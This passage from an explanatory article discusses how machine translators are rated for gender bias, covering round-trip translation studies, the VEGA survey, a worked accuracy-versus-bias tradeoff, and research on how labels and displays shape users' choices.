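In the 2024 paper, Lakkaraju and colleagues used round-trip translation again, this time to test its effect on the bias of sentiment programs. *The Effect of Round-Trip Translation on Fairness in Sentiment Analysis* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2021) had found that translating texts into another language and back consistently reduced the gaps between groups, by up to 47%. Lakkaraju's team used Google's translator with Spanish and Danish as the middle languages. They tested template sentences as well as real conversations with two chatbots, one that teaches people to solve a Rubik's Cube and one that answers students' questions about their university.

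In the real conversations, the round trip usually reduced the measured bias. The largest reduction was 68%, for one neural network scoring the university chatbot's replies after a round trip through Danish. With the template sentences, the same network's bias score rose from 0.6 to 1.8 through Danish and to 5.8 through Spanish. Some scores also rose in the real conversations. Another network's score for users' messages to the Rubik's Cube chatbot rose from 0.6 to 4.2 through Spanish. The university conversations were also partly artificial, because the researchers didn't know the students' genders and added "Hey boy" or "Hey girl" to some of the messages.

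The 2018 translator ratings used only template sentences. If templates and real conversations can give opposite results for sentiment programs, a translator's rating may not predict how it will handle the posts that a startup's customers write. Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested each combination of translator and sentiment program as a whole, though the combination table was meant to make such tests unnecessary.

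## Showing the rating to users and weighing bias against accuracy

### VEGA and the user survey

A gender rating doesn't measure how well a translator works, so a startup that looked only at the rating could end up with a worse product. Google's translator got the middle rating with Arabic even though it garbled the job titles. Bernagozzi and colleagues therefore covered accuracy as well as gender bias in VEGA, a virtual environment they demonstrated in 2021. Users can explore translation services interactively and compare their ratings using different visuals. The researchers described VEGA as the first environment of its kind.

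Later in 2021, the same four researchers published their user survey in *IEEE Internet Computing*, along with a proposed way to visualize the rating. They wanted to know how users perceive bias in translators, whether users appreciate the visualization, and how users might use it to weigh bias against accuracy. In their 2023 review, Srivastava and colleagues report that the ratings were useful to people and call the results promising. They give no figures and don't explain whether "useful" means that people liked the ratings or chose better translators with them.

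Few other researchers had studied users. *Exploring gender biases in ML and AI academic research*, a 2022 literature review, found user studies in only 8 of the 120 papers it covered. In one, a survey of 44 people, about 90% understood the concept of gender bias. But people who understand the concept may still not notice bias or mind it. Otterbacher and colleagues showed image search results to 280 people in the US, the UK and India, and those who scored higher on a test of sexist attitudes tended not to see the bias in the results. Wang and Chen found that 202 university students preferred a career recommender that followed gender stereotypes to one that didn't, apparently because its suggestions matched their own assumptions.

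These findings support having an independent rating, since they suggest that many users would not notice a biased translator on their own. They also mean that an agency can't judge its rating by whether users like the translators it recommends.

### An invented example of the tradeoff

Suppose a buyer can choose between two translators, with these invented error rates:

| | Translator A | Translator B |
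|---|---|---|
| Errors of meaning per 1,000 sentences, leaving out gender | 30 | 60 |
| Changes of gender per 100 people mentioned | 20 | 5 |

Translator A is more accurate, and translator B is less biased. A manufacturer wants to translate a repair manual that has 1,000 sentences and mentions 20 people. It should expect 34 mistakes from A (30 errors of meaning and 4 changes of gender) and 61 from B (60 errors of meaning and 1 change of gender), so A is the better choice.

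A university wants to translate staff biographies of the same length, which mention people 800 times. With A, it should expect 30 errors of meaning and 160 changes of gender, or 190 mistakes. With B, it should expect 60 errors of meaning and 40 changes of gender, or 100 mistakes, so it should choose B.

The two translators make equally many mistakes when a text of 1,000 sentences mentions people 200 times. This assumes that every mistake matters equally, which users may not accept. If *n* is the number of mentions and a user considers a change of gender *w* times as bad as an error of meaning, B is the better choice when

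0.15 × *w* × *n* > 30

because B makes 15 fewer changes of gender per 100 mentions but 30 more errors of meaning. For a user who considers a change of gender three times as bad, B becomes the better choice at 67 mentions. The manufacturer might set *w* below 1, since a wrong instruction in a repair manual could injure someone.

The three rating levels don't provide enough information for this calculation. A buyer who knows that A is rated BS and B is rated DSBS still doesn't know how many people's genders each would change. A translator with the best rating would be no safer for the university, because it can get that rating by changing people's genders. To choose well, both buyers would need error rates for their own language and kind of text.

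There may also be no tradeoff between accuracy and bias. If one translator is both more accurate and less biased, every user should choose it. Removing bias from other kinds of software can make it less accurate. *Exploring gender biases in ML and AI academic research* describes a technique that made a classification system fairer but reduced its overall accuracy by 6.1%. In translation, however, turning "she" into "he" is itself an error, so a translator that gets better at keeping stated genders becomes both more accurate and less biased.

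### When the accuracy score favors one gender

This overlap makes the accuracy score harder to interpret. If the score already penalizes changes of gender, showing it beside a bias rating counts those mistakes twice. The example avoids this by leaving gender out of the first row, but a standard accuracy score doesn't leave gender out.

The score may also favor one gender. Suppose a program measures accuracy by counting how many words a translation shares with a human translator's version. The English sentence "The dentist closed the door" doesn't specify the dentist's gender, but the human translator happened to write "El dentista cerró la puerta", with a male dentist. A machine translation with the same words scores five out of five. "La dentista cerró la puerta", with a female dentist, is equally correct but scores four.

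If the human translators usually chose the masculine form, a machine translator that made everyone male would score higher for accuracy than one that varied the gender. The display would then show a tradeoff between bias and accuracy that came only from the scoring method. Savoldi and colleagues dealt with this in their editing study by scoring each translation against both a feminine and a masculine version.

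Developers now mostly use neural scoring programs, which match human judgments better than word counts do. These programs could still give higher scores to translations in one gender, and researchers worry that relying on them may reinforce gender bias. An agency could check for this by taking English sentences that don't specify a gender and scoring two translations of each that differ only in gender. The two should get the same score. If the masculine versions score higher on average, the agency should correct the accuracy scores before showing them beside the bias ratings.

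### How far the nutrition label is a guide

Srivastava and colleagues compare their ratings to nutrition labels, citing a finding that more than 60% of consumers use the label's information about sugar. They also compare the ratings to the labels that manufacturers themselves produce for cars' fuel economy and appliances' energy use.

The US Food and Drug Administration designs the template for food labels and issues guidelines for measuring nutritional value, and the Department of Agriculture may also regulate foods such as meat and poultry. Translator ratings have no comparable regulator. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that even the food label is unfinished, since its requirements keep changing and the industry sometimes tries to weaken them. The makers of translators could put similar pressure on a rating agency, and no law requires them to display its ratings.

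A nutrition label lists amounts, such as grams of sugar, so someone with diabetes and someone training for a marathon can each decide how much is too much. The translator rating is instead a verdict, and the manufacturer and the university in the example would both see the same one. A closer equivalent of the food label would list, for each language, the share of women and men whose gender changed in translation.

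Food is also easier to label than a translator because every packet follows the same recipe. A translator's behavior varies with the language and the text, and its maker can change it at any time without telling customers, so an agency would have to print the date of each test and repeat the tests regularly.

Srivastava and colleagues list the meaning of the labels as an open problem. They want clear and consistent labels, but note that using only "biased" and "unbiased" might leave too many systems undecided to be useful in practice. They are also unsure whether a rating should include socially relevant information or only what is statistically rigorous. Their group has continued to work on this. *Rating AI Models for Robustness through a Causal Lens* (Lakkaraju, 2026), a doctoral project that Srivastava supervised, aims to turn measurements of a model's behavior into "user-understandable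 trust ratings" for comparing and selecting models.

### How the display changes the choice

A much larger set of experiments shows that the form of a display can change what people choose. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,500 people to choose between fairer and better-performing computer models that invest money. In the main experiment, 1,326 US residents each made 48 choices between a model that paid men and women the same return and one that paid more on average but favored one gender. For example, the fair model might return 50% to everyone, while the biased one returned 40% to men and 80% to women, an average of 60%.

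The researchers showed participants only what each model had paid to men and to women, either in a written description or in a bar chart, without stating the average return or the size of the bias. Participants who read the text chose the fair model more often. Gaba and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that written numbers make it easier to work out the difference between two values, while a chart draws attention to its tallest bar. Changing the charts' color and orientation made little difference.

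Given the same information, women chose the fair model more often than men did. Participants accepted more bias when investing for themselves than when investing for a client. If this carries over to translators, a startup choosing one for its customers might care more about bias than a person choosing one for private use.

Participants didn't always choose the fair model because it was fair. In the example above, a man who invested for himself would earn 50% from the fair model and 40% from the biased one, so he could choose the fair one out of self-interest. Gaba and colleagues switched the favored gender in half of the cases so that neither gender consistently benefited. But when participants explained their decisions, some said they preferred the model that had treated people like them better. Others calculated the bias and avoided it, and others ignored it and looked only at the average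 return.

The most worrying result for a rating agency is that participants were less likely to choose a model the researchers had labeled as biased, even when it was the fairer of the two. The label influenced their choices more than the figures showing unequal pay for men and women under a model.

Two of the three translator ratings have the word "biased" in their names, including the one for a translator that preserves every pronoun. If people react to these names as they did to the labels on the investment models, they would tend to avoid a translator that makes no mistakes. A plain statement such as "kept the gender of 38 out of 40 people" would reduce this risk and fit the finding that people notice unfairness more readily in text than in charts.

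The comparison is limited because investing is simpler than translation. Participants could read both the bias and the performance as rates of return, but a buyer of translations has to compare changed genders with errors of meaning. Some of the same researchers have since tested five more elaborate tools that visualize how a model behaves (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), and they note that people of different backgrounds view and trust the same systems differently. A display like VEGA's would therefore need testing with a varied group of users, ideally by giving them two translators and a task for which one is clearly better.

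### Helping users judge a single translation

A rating describes a service in general, but someone about to send a message in a language they can't read needs to know whether that particular translation is good enough. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, studied 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little Spanish. Each read 20 sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish machine translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbor or needed a bilingual person to check it first. Half of the translations were safe to share, according to the majority judgment of five bilingual people.

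Participants first decided without help. They then saw one kind of feedback and decided again. The researchers assigned each person one of four kinds:

- Error highlights marked suspect words in the Spanish and showed how serious each error was.
- A language model's explanation assessed the translation in a few English sentences.
- A back-translation showed the Spanish text translated into English again by Google Translate.
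- A question-and-answer table listed questions about the original text, with one set of answers based on the original and another based on the back-translation. Colors showed whether the answers matched.

All of these except the error highlights significantly improved people's decisions. The table helped most, and participants also rated it the most helpful, the most trustworthy and the least tiring. Highlights and explanations, which judge the translation directly, led people to change their minds more often, but also to change more right decisions to wrong ones. Only about 18 of the 73 participants received each kind of feedback, so the exact ranking is less certain than the overall advantage of letting users compare the texts themselves.

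A bias rating is also a direct judgment, so this result gives an agency another reason to show users the evidence behind its ratings, for example some of the test sentences beside their translations. But Ki and colleagues tested artificial errors in health guidance, and people deciding whether to share a sentence may behave differently from people choosing a translation service.

Back-translation, the second half of a round trip, is also less reliable for gender than for other errors. When "She is a good friend" comes back from Turkish as "He is a good friend", the user will suspect a mistake in the Turkish, though there is none. With French sentences like "Il est une infirmière", the user will miss a real mistake because it disappears in the English. The question-and-answer table would have both problems, because half of its answers come from the back-translation.

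A startup that automatically translates and publishes its customers' posts would still need a rating, since nobody would read either kind of feedback before each post appeared. The startup could use a rating to choose its translator and then offer customers a preview with a question-and-answer table. For languages like Turkish, the preview would need a note that the original sentence doesn't specify "he" or "she".
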